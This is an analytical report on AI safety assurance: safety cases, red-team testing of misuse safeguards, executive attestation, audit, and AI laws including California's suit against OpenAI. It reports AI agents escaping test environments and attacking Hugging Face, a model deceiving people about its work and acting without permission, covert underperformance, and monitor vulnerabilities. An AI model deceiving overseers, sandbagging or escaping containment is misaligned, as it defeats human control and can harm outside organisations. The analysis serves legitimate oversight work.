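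Multiplying the rates from the separate tests gives a combined rate of 0.6%, comfortably below 1%. One defeater is that a single disguise may get past both the refusals and the classifier, which would make the multiplication wrong. Another is that the tests may have used single requests, while real attackers hold long conversations. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic warned that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may respond well at first and then give harmful information as the user gradually changes the context.

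A tester can address both defeaters by sending 3,000 attempts through all three controls, with skilled users and long conversations in the proportions she expects from real attackers. She sets the pass mark beforehand. If the true rate were exactly 1%, she would expect 30 successes. The chance of 20 or fewer would be below 5%, as would the chance of 40 or more, so 20 or fewer supports the sub-claim and 40 or more refutes it. Anything in between leaves the question open.

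If the controls failed independently, about 18 attempts would succeed. If 5% of attempts came from people who knew the disguise, about 58 would succeed. That would invalidate the safety case, because the developer could no longer claim a success rate of 1% or less. The risk of an outbreak might still be below the limit, but the developer would have no argument that it was.

The assumption that skilled users make up 5% of attempts is itself a guess. With the same failure rates, the combined rate passes 1% once their share reaches about 1.5%, so the developer should report how the conclusion changes with that share. Halving the account check's failure rate would bring the combined rate down to 0.96%, just under the limit, but repeating the test would probably produce about 29 successes, which wouldn't show whether the true rate is under the limit. The developer would need a stronger repair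 or a far larger test. It could also raise the limit to 2%, but anyone who had kept the earlier version of the safety case would see the change.

### Unable, blocked or not inclined

The developer in this example has to rely on safeguards because its model can help. With a weaker model, it could use capability tests to argue that the model is unable to cause the harm. If novices do no better in the laboratory with the model than with an internet search, it hardly matters whether the classifier works. This argument also covers a thief who runs the stolen weights on his own computers, where no classifier would stop him. However, the testers must have drawn out the model's full ability by removing its refusals and supplying good tools, and the argument fails if the model deliberately underperforms. The developer can no longer use this argument once the model crosses the capability threshold.

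From then on, the developer has to argue that its safeguards would stop the harm, using evidence from red-teaming of the whole system by people at least as skilled as the adversary. That standard is harder to meet when the possible adversary is the model itself, since each new model may be a better attacker than the last. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company therefore has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

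In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Until OpenAI fixes a vulnerability and someone tests the fix, it is a possible defeater for a safety case that relies on that monitoring.

If a model could get past any safeguard its developer knew how to build, the developer would have to argue that the model is not inclined to cause harm. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, is examining an argument of this kind at OpenAI. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

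- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The previous two claims depend on the claim about detection, because finding no attempts is weak evidence if a model can hide them. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about misconduct than its predecessor's did, which weakens most of the argument.

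Tests of a model's inclinations provide stronger evidence of bad behaviour than of good behaviour. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, which measure how well a model does what people intend. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that the model was more deceptive about what it had and had not done, and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Those results were reason enough to hold it back, but good results would have been weaker grounds for releasing it, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently. A person may also trick a well-behaved model into helping with something harmful.

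A developer can combine these arguments and change the weight it puts on each. During training, when OpenAI is less certain of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, alignment and system-level controls matter more. This order is sensible because a model in use cannot stay isolated. But it also means that OpenAI relies more on the argument from inclination, which is the hardest to test, as more people can reach the model.

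OpenAI faced a related problem in August, when it kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller ones, partly to gather more evidence of alignment, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The smaller runs were prudent, but evidence from them supports going ahead with the larger run only if we assume that a model trained at greater scale will behave similarly.

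### Anthropic's reports and METR's reviews

Google DeepMind's framework calls for a safety case once a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic's Risk Reports serve much the same purpose. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report covers events only up to July 15. Eight days after that date, Anthropic began the search that uncovered its models' intrusions into real organisations. Readers of any such report have to ask what has happened since its cut-off date.

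METR has reviewed several of these arguments. Its reviews show how an outsider can examine the reasoning separately from the conclusion:

- In October 2025, METR examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that Anthropic also applied the assessment to future models within a stated scope, so the company needed some way to tell when a new model fell outside it.
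- In March 2026, METR reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6. It covered the version of February 11 and then a revised one that Anthropic sent on March 3. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) judges that Anthropic represented the evidence clearly in general, but that further analysis would improve the report in places.
- In May 2026, METR turned to Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support this. METR kept that verdict in an updated version of the review, which METR wrote to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make.

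The verdict of May 2026 does not mean that the risk was high, because a poor argument can still have a true conclusion. Zvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised METR's position that October as questioning the risk report's method while affirming that the risk was low. METR's agreement on the level of risk may be enough for a company deciding what to do today, but it is less useful for the next model, because the company will want to reuse the method.

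Confidentiality limits what everyone else can learn from these reviews. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. In November 2026, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic was developing AI, drawing on benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's many redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster.

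The reviewer can partly remedy this by saying whether the hidden material mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. This tells the public what METR judged, though the public still has to trust that judgment.

### OpenAI's promise of September 28

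On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for successful results, continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* adds that this documentation would ideally rise to the level of safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". The company also doubted that developers could make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody can fully anticipate.

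The OpenAI guidelines that followed apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends that developers review training data for tasks that reward cheating and block a run if the model recognises tests too often. Staff should store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, and a live monitor should be able to pause a run automatically before harm occurs. Zvi's outline of the guidelines adds that staff write down dissents beforehand, and that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run.

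Most of these items are controls and procedures. A developer could adopt them all and still need to show its readers why they are enough. Zvi thought that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice, but he doubted that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning on its frontier models on October 1, three days after publishing the guidelines. It had added safeguards and barred internet access during training, as Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. When it published the guidelines, the company was still working on a framework to codify the practices, so it probably restarted without a full safety case. By November 18, it said it had introduced safety cases and that a model needed a safety review before advancing to each new stage.

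Around the start of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that every company should have to show that its safeguards are adequate when its models are about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can still monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows. It would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a limit set by perplexity alone. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

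### The Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for how they affect people's reasoning, and would prefer that developers focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. That describes the method fairly, but the worst known failure of a safety case happened in an industry that already knew the method well.

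On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod military surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems and the defence ministry's project team had prepared a safety case for the fleet in the preceding years. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss. BAE Systems and the project team had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left many hazards open or unclassified, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work anyway.

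A developer that has released a dozen models without a catastrophe might make the same assumption. A reviewer can check for it by asking which hazards are still open and whether the safety case has ever changed a decision. Time pressure also makes a safety case more likely to become mere paperwork. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* reports that David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and argued in October 2026 that the company's sprint from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI said that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. This is one former employee's account, and launch reports are not necessarily safety cases, but the pressure he described would tempt people to start from the conclusion.

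Some remedies have someone write down the opposing view. OpenAI's guidelines ask for dissents before a run begins, when they can still affect it. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR assessed the risk at four companies itself instead of starting from an argument a company had drafted. An earlier paper by Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers read a "risk case", which sets out the reasons to think a system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities considered and rejected risk cases, and that the designers of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason to be cautious about the name and the format, but it is a weaker objection to having a competent opponent write down the other side.

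### What the AI version left out

Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that AI researchers rely on the reputation of safety cases but have adopted little of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepted what remains. AI researchers have mostly written about the decision to deploy a finished model. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not simply because they passed tests. AI developers cannot cite the method's record in other industries as a reason to trust it if they drop the parts that made it work there.

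This criticism is persuasive about timing. OpenAI's July incident happened during an evaluation of an unreleased model, so a safety case written only for release would have come too late. The September guidelines are a step toward what Feakins and colleagues want, since they apply during training. However, separate documents for each stage could still miss problems that begin in one stage and do harm in another.

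It is less clear how much of the older method AI developers can use. Engineers know a great deal about how a crack in a fan blade spreads, but nobody can yet trace most of a model's behaviour to particular choices in its training. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of the quantitative methods may not work well for such uncertain systems. Their worked example, on deception and weapons capabilities, uses evidence from published research. It shows how to arrange a through-life argument, but not that making one would have revealed a danger that testing missed.

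The British rule for deciding when a risk is low enough also transfers imperfectly to AI. The owner of a risk must keep reducing it until the sacrifice needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For a risk of human extinction, almost no sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate, so a strict reading could forbid deployment even at a tiny probability. A loose reading would let a developer racing its competitors count every week of delay as a sacrifice. At present, the developer usually chooses which reading to apply.

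### Register, safety case and attestation

In the misuse example, suppose the test of all three controls together returns 58 successes. The tester enters the result in the risk-control register the same day, next to the three controls and their owners' names, and marks the failure as open. Her entry is correct even if no one has yet worked out what the result means for the risk of an outbreak.

The people who wrote the safety case withdraw the claim that the controls let through no more than 1% of attempts. They then have to find another argument for the top claim or tell the company that they no longer have one.

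A management attestation makes a named person accountable for its claims. If an executive had signed that the controls met the 1% criterion from January to March, and the test covered those months, she would have to answer for that statement. Neither the tester's accurate register nor a well-argued safety case that she had not read would excuse her.

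## Management attestation: what an executive would sign

An executive can be held accountable for a statement only if someone can check whether it was true. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC prescribes the wording of the certification that chief executives and chief financial officers sign, and they may not change it. AI developers have no prescribed certification, and anyone drafting one has to start from what a tester would need to prove the signed statement false.

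### Elements of a checkable statement

Seven elements do most of the work:

- Signatory: a named person with the authority to delay a release or pay for a repair. Nobody can ask "the company" what it knew in June.
- Systems covered: the models, the customer routes, and whether training and testing count. OpenAI's products had safeguards in July that its hacking evaluation lacked, so a signature covering "our models" would have left readers guessing.
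- Criteria: the written specification of each control, with a version number, because a reference to "our policy" changes its meaning with every revision.
- Date or period: a statement about December 31 alone is compatible with a control that was off until December 30.
- Basis: the tests and records behind the conclusion, and who produced them.
- Known exceptions: every failure the signatory knows about, including those her staff have since repaired.
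- Responsibility for error: who corrects the statement, how quickly, and what the signatory faces if she knew it was false.

Officers sign Sarbanes-Oxley certifications based on what they know, so an officer who avoids learning about problems could be safer signing than one who looks for them. Section 302 reduces this risk by also requiring officers to state that they designed their controls so that important information reaches them. An AI attestation needs a similar clause for the same reason.

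Here is a specimen of about 100 words, using the account reviews that fell behind in December:

> I am the chief safety officer of Example AI. From October 1 to December 31, 2026, our biological-misuse classifier screened every customer request to Model X, and trained staff reviewed every flagged conversation within 24 hours, as version 3 of our control standard requires, with these exceptions: in December, 310 reviews missed the deadline, all by more than six days, and an untrained worker closed 90 other flags. I rely on daily comparisons of the request and classifier logs, the recorded times of all reviews, internal audit's re-reading of 60 random flags, and signed statements from both controls' owners. I will publish a correction within five working days of learning that any of this is wrong.
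>
> Jane Example, January 20, 2027

Launch announcements, by contrast, contain sentences like this invented one: "We maintain robust, layered safeguards against misuse and rigorously monitor our systems." If the classifier had been off for one group of customers throughout November, Jane Example's statement would have been false from the first unscreened request, but the company could still defend the announcement because it had other layers and other customers.

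The specimen also makes the company look worse than the launch announcement does, because it discloses 400 failures that the announcement doesn't mention. Companies will therefore seldom publish such an attestation voluntarily, even if their controls are good.

The specimen covers only the classifier's operation, and a classifier could screen every request and still be useless. To cover design, the executive could add a test result. Suppose expert attackers got past the classifier in 3 of 600 attempts. She can sign for that count, but not for a claim that the classifier meets a limit of one success in 200. Although 3 in 600 is exactly that rate, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is about 1.3%, assuming the attempts were a random sample. Zero successes in 600 attempts would only just have supported the claim.

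### Sub-certification

Jane Example relied on other people who watched the classifier run. Many listed companies formalise this kind of reliance through sub-certification, in which each person who runs a control signs a statement about it for their manager, and the manager signs a combined statement for the executive. Sarbanes-Oxley does not require sub-certification, but the practice gives officers a way to support their claim that important information reaches them.

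In the example, the engineer responsible for the classifier signs a statement that it screened every request and attaches the log comparison. The head of account reviews signs a statement that 310 reviews were late and that an untrained worker closed 90 flags. Their manager combines the two statements and adds anything neither could see, such as a customer route that opened in November.

The 310 late reviews could easily become "holiday delays" in the manager's summary and be left out of the executive's. To prevent this, a company can require staff to report exceptions up the chain in their original wording, and require anyone who removes an exception to sign for the removal.

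People may also sign without checking. Suppose an executive relies on 40 sub-certificates, and there is a 5% chance that each signer signed without checking. If those lapses are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one sub-certificate is unchecked. She can reduce the risk by having someone test a few sub-certificates without warning after each round.

A harder problem is that every sub-certificate can be accurate while nobody signs for what falls between them. Anthropic and its partner Irregular could each have signed truthfully for their own part of the work, despite the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test environments open to the internet. Somebody has to sign for how the parts fit together, and where a partner runs the environment, the partner has to sign too.

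A fixed schedule is also a poor way to time some of these signatures. A statement for the quarter ending June 30 would have had to mention that OpenAI's agents had reached the internet in May. But SEC rules give large companies 40 days to file a quarterly report, so a statement on the same deadline could have come about a month after OpenAI resumed its evaluations on July 7. If the person responsible for containment had needed to sign before each restart, they would have had to decide on July 6, when the only evidence for the rebuilt store was three failed attempts to reach the internet. They might still have signed, but they would have had to write down their basis for doing so.

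### Approvals in company frameworks

Under the companies' own rules, executives already sign off on some things, but these are mostly decisions, such as publishing a Risk Report at Anthropic or starting a training run at OpenAI.

An approval records someone's decision to accept a risk. The decision may be unwise, but the approval cannot be false in the way a statement about last quarter's logs can. A pledge about future conduct, such as the voluntary accord six technology chiefs signed at the White House in September 2026, also cannot be false when it is signed, unless the signatories never meant to keep it.

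Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to an attestation, since each describes the safeguards in place on a stated date. To turn one into an attestation, Anthropic would also have to state that the listed controls operated throughout the reporting period, give the evidence for this, and disclose any failures.

### What the laws require

According to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025), California's SB 53 was the first US law to regulate developers of frontier models. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for catastrophic risks. Fortune (2026) summarises the definition of these risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

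SB 53 also prohibits developers from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the prohibition also covers statements about "implementation of, or compliance with" their frameworks. It exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". A large developer that breaks these rules, or fails to follow its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue to recover the penalty.

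New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Under the version the legislature passed in 2025, developers could not "knowingly make false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about their safety documents. Amendments in 2026 brought the act close to California's law, including the duty to comply with a published framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

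Both laws penalize false statements, but neither requires a company to make precise ones or anyone to sign that the controls worked. If Jane Example's company published nothing about its account reviews, it would have made no misleading statement about them. It might have broken its framework, but the attorney general would have to discover that before taking action.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, would require a signature from an auditor but not from an executive. The draft of July 22, 2026, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, copies California's phrase "write, implement, comply with" and requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to examine its compliance and internal controls. The audit report must include the "signature of the lead auditor certifying the results of the audit".

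For the largest developers, the bill adds a licensed verification organisation that reports at least every six months. A senior person at the organisation must sign a statement that the report is "accurate and does not omit any material information". The developer must say in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations. The developer faces a penalty for a material misrepresentation in the resulting report to the government, but the bill does not require an executive to sign that report. The developer must also register a point of contact, who answers enquiries but does not attest to anything.

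| | Duty to follow the framework | Rule on false statements | Maximum civil penalty | Signature on the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Yes | Covers statements about catastrophic risk and compliance; good-faith exception | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Close to California's after the 2026 amendments | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
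| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | Mainly covers reports published when a model is released; must be knowing; good-faith exception | $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately | Auditors only |

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, management signs first, but the FRONTIER Act would require a signature only from the outside verification organisation, not from the people who run the controls. The auditor would have no management statement to test and would have to work out what the company was claiming. A short amendment could fix this by having an executive sign the same words about accuracy and omissions that the bill already prescribes for the verification organisation.

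The federal bill's rule on false statements is also narrower than California's. It prohibits a developer from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression in the report that accompanies a new or substantially changed model. It would ordinarily not cover a misleading blog post about how the company isolates its test environments.

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. That would probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, although lawyers could argue over what counts as new. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, and California has used such laws against OpenAI.

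### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisances, but not SB 53. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the public nuisance section covers harms to a community or a considerable number of people. No court has ruled on either claim.

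The state alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public with several kinds of assurance:

- It had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products.
- It monitored its models robustly.
- Its test environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and doing damage.
- It ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

According to the state, OpenAI broke its own internal policies, left out protections during training and testing, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI described it as a "warning shot".

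The best-known figure in the case comes from the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta describing the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that took over a server might both count as a loss of control.

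The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Myrow (2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*) that the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state disputes that account and cites an agent's intrusion into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

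Pusateri also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He listed detailed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards among the company's responses (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic's incidents support his point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but they do not establish whether OpenAI's assurances were true.

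The state wants court-ordered changes, any profits the court finds OpenAI made through the alleged misconduct, and civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. California courts have previously counted each misleading communication or each person deceived as a violation, which could produce a far larger sum. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that the suit might also produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other.

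A management attestation might not have prevented the attack, but it would have made this dispute much narrower. Words such as "robust" and "appropriate" leave room to argue that OpenAI's monitoring worked on its products, or that the monitors raised alerts and only the response failed. Suppose an executive had signed a statement in early July that no agent in a hacking evaluation had reached the internet since April 1. OpenAI's own timeline would show that this was false, and the remaining questions would be what she knew and what she had done to find out.

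### Four premises and their weak points

An attestation adds little unless signing makes executives look at the controls, criteria exist for judging what they sign, they have a real basis for signing, and they face consequences for a false statement.

If the form requires only a signature, an executive who signs dozens of documents a week may sign it without a second thought and leave the work to lawyers, who will examine the wording rather than the classifier. If the form also requires a log comparison and a list of exceptions, someone has to produce them, though not necessarily the executive, and their absence is easier to notice than if the form had not required them. The signature also gives staff who know about a failure a regular occasion to report it, and makes it riskier for their managers to suppress the report.

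The premise about criteria is weaker because developers write most of their own criteria. SB 53 requires a company to comply with a framework it drafts itself, so the easiest way to avoid liability is to promise less. An executive signing an attestation would have a personal reason to prefer "appropriate monitoring" to "review within 24 hours". Removing such numbers from the framework protects both the company and the executive, but leaves the public without a commitment it can check.

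Some events in early 2026 are consistent with this fear but don't prove it. Anthropic dropped some hard commitments in February, weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it gave other reasons. According to Fortune, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the same month that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing a new coding model. Any company watching that dispute could have concluded that a specific promise gives critics something to enforce.

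One response is to have someone other than the company set the minimum criteria. The FRONTIER Act would have an official at the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days and review them every year. Those requirements could still be vague, since the bill mainly requires information on how a developer carries out certain processes. A more dependable remedy would be to require the attestation itself to state the share of traffic screened, the number of late reviews, and the attackers' success rate in the latest test. The company would then have to sign for those figures however cautiously it wrote its framework.

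Executives have no basis for signing some claims. OpenAI has doubts about whether it would catch Astra covertly underperforming, so nobody there could responsibly sign that the model has no hidden abilities. A sensible attestation covers only facts that the company's records can establish, such as whether the classifier ran and who responded to its alerts. The executive should list what she cannot know in the same document, because readers may otherwise take a signature on a classifier's uptime as a verdict on the model's safety. That verdict belongs in the safety case, alongside the assumptions it depends on.

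The penalty for a false statement also has to be large enough to deter one. Large developers under SB 53 have annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalty is larger, and a 90-day violation could cost $90 million, but the company would pay it. Sarbanes-Oxley also punishes individual officers. An officer who wilfully certifies a financial report that they know does not comply faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $5 million, although that offence concerns the report as a whole and not the statement about controls.

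Severe personal penalties may lead capable people to refuse the job and colleagues to keep bad news from the signatory to protect her. A law can reduce both effects by punishing the concealment of a known failure much more heavily than the failure itself. Jane Example should be safer disclosing 310 late reviews than signing a clean statement while knowing about them. The good-faith exceptions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act protect honest mistakes, but neither gives a company a comparable reward for voluntarily disclosing its failures.

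### What Sarbanes-Oxley achieved

Executives of listed companies have signed statements about their companies' controls for more than 20 years, and the results partly support the practice. When executives signed under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act alone, they disclosed few weaknesses. *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (Ge and McVay, 2005) found 261 companies that had reported at least one material weakness in a little over two years. In the first year that section 404 required formal assessments and outside opinions, roughly one in six of the larger companies reported one.

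The two groups of companies differ, and some of the early disclosures came from companies preparing for section 404. Still, the jump suggests that testing uncovers more than requiring a signature does. An AI law that required only a signature would probably have similarly disappointing results.

Compliance cost much more than the SEC expected. The SEC had estimated that management's assessment would cost each company about $91,000 a year, excluding the auditor's fees. In a 2009 study, it found that companies subject to both the assessment and the auditor's opinion had spent an average of about $2.9 million a year, which fell to about $2.3 million after regulators relaxed the rules in 2007. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the size at which section 404 first applied. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously,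 as Congress had intended, but compliance reduced the market value of small companies on balance.

Cost is a weaker objection for frontier AI. The developers that the FRONTIER Act classes as very large have each spent at least $10 billion on AI within three years, so even $10 million a year for attestation would be at most about 0.3% of their average annual AI spending over that period. Delay might be a bigger problem than the expense, especially if staff had to sign before each restart of an experiment.

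Accounts also became more reliable when companies repaired their controls. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues (2008) studied accruals, the estimates of money earned or owed but not yet paid, which are among the easiest figures to distort. Accruals were less reliable at companies with weak controls, and improved at those whose auditors confirmed a repair. These companies may have been improving in other ways too, so the repairs may not explain all of the change.

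The least encouraging evidence is that management reports often fail to give early warning of weak controls. Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed the weakness while the errors were occurring, and the share fell over time. The rest had reported effective controls, often with an auditor's agreement. Large companies and those that needed outside funding were less likely to disclose a weakness, and most frontier AI developers fit that description.

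The study looked only at companies whose accounts later proved wrong, so it does not show that two thirds of all clean statements were false. If 60 of 1,000 companies have a weakness that will lead to a correction, and a third of those disclose it, 20 give a warning and 40 sign a clean statement. If the other 940 also sign clean statements, 40 of the 980 clean statements are wrong, or about 4%. In this example, a clean statement lowers an investor's estimate of the risk only from 6% to about 4%, while a warning raises it to 100%.

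Nobody could yet repeat this calculation for AI safety with real figures. Companies have to correct false financial accounts, and the corrections show researchers which earlier statements were wrong, but an AI developer may never learn that its classifier missed a request for help with a pathogen. Regulators could partly fill this gap by keeping every attestation and comparing it with the incidents that later come to light, including those that companies report in confidence.

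Punishment for false certification has been uneven. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive tried for it under Sarbanes-Oxley. His lawyers argued that subordinates hid the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005, although all five of the company's former chief financial officers had pleaded guilty. An Alabama judge later held him liable for about $2.9 billion in a civil suit. Prosecutors would have had a stronger case if his subordinates had sent him written exceptions each quarter.

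*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (Rice, Weber and Wu, 2015) found no sign that companies were penalized more for failing to report a weakness. After companies corrected their financial statements, lawsuits and the departure of managers and auditors were more common at those that had disclosed a weakness beforehand. Part of the reason may be that an earlier warning shows what the executives knew. OpenAI now faces a similar problem, because the most quoted number in California's suit is one that the company allegedly supplied itself. If courts and regulators treat such admissions mainly as evidence against the people who make them, executives who are asked to list known exceptions will have a good reason to avoid learning of any.

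## Internal audit and board oversight

An executive can avoid hearing about many failures if everyone who finds them works for her. Internal auditors work inside the company but report to the board. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, was among the first to propose such a function for AI developers. He argued that dangerous capabilities can appear without anyone noticing, and that the developers did not seem to follow best practice in governing risk. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues took up the proposal and worked through how a company could design the function.

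A safety team that tests its own work usually knows that work better than an auditor could, but it is less able to get bad findings to the board. Suppose the head of account reviews finds that 310 reviews were late. She tells the head of safety, who wants approval for a launch next week and can decide that nobody else needs to know. If an internal auditor finds the same thing, the chief audit executive, who runs internal audit, reports it to a committee of the board. Management can dispute the finding but cannot keep it from the directors.

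Internal auditors also choose what to examine according to risk, without waiting to be asked. They list everything in the company they could audit, rank the risks, and propose a plan for the next year, which the board approves. An illustrative plan from Gomez and colleagues gives 100 days to the developer's tests for dangerous hacking ability, 100 to its safety classifier and 80 to incident response, partly because nobody has tested it. The list is also useful on its own, because an auditor who listed every place where a model runs with its safeguards off would have had a good chance of noticing that Anthropic's security work had left out its test environments.

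The auditor then tracks each failing until there is evidence that it has been fixed. In a sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company has deleted conversations under its normal retention rules before investigators could use them. The auditor recommends keeping flagged sessions for about 90 days, and the finding has a named owner and a due date. For the late reviews, hiring more reviewers in January would not be enough to close the finding. A retest in February would show little, because nobody is on holiday then. The auditor should keep the finding open until the next holiday, or test the process by sending half the reviewers home for a day. Auditors cannot give orders, so an open finding does not stop anyone's work. But if there had been an open finding on OpenAI's package store in July 2026, whoever restarted the evaluations would have had to do so with the finding on record.

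### Models, systems or governance

Gomez and colleagues distinguish three levels of audit. At the model level, auditors check whether a model's behaviour and its classifiers meet the company's safety objectives. At the system level, they examine what surrounds the model, such as logging, access to weights and incident response. At the governance level, they check whether the right people make decisions with the right information.

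An audit at only one of these levels can miss a serious problem. A model-level audit does not protect against theft of the weights. A system-level audit can show whether the company would notice a jailbreak, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. A governance-level audit can find orderly committees in a company whose technical controls are failing. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched, which attackers then exploited.

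| Level of audit | How fast assurance decays | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | High | High | High |
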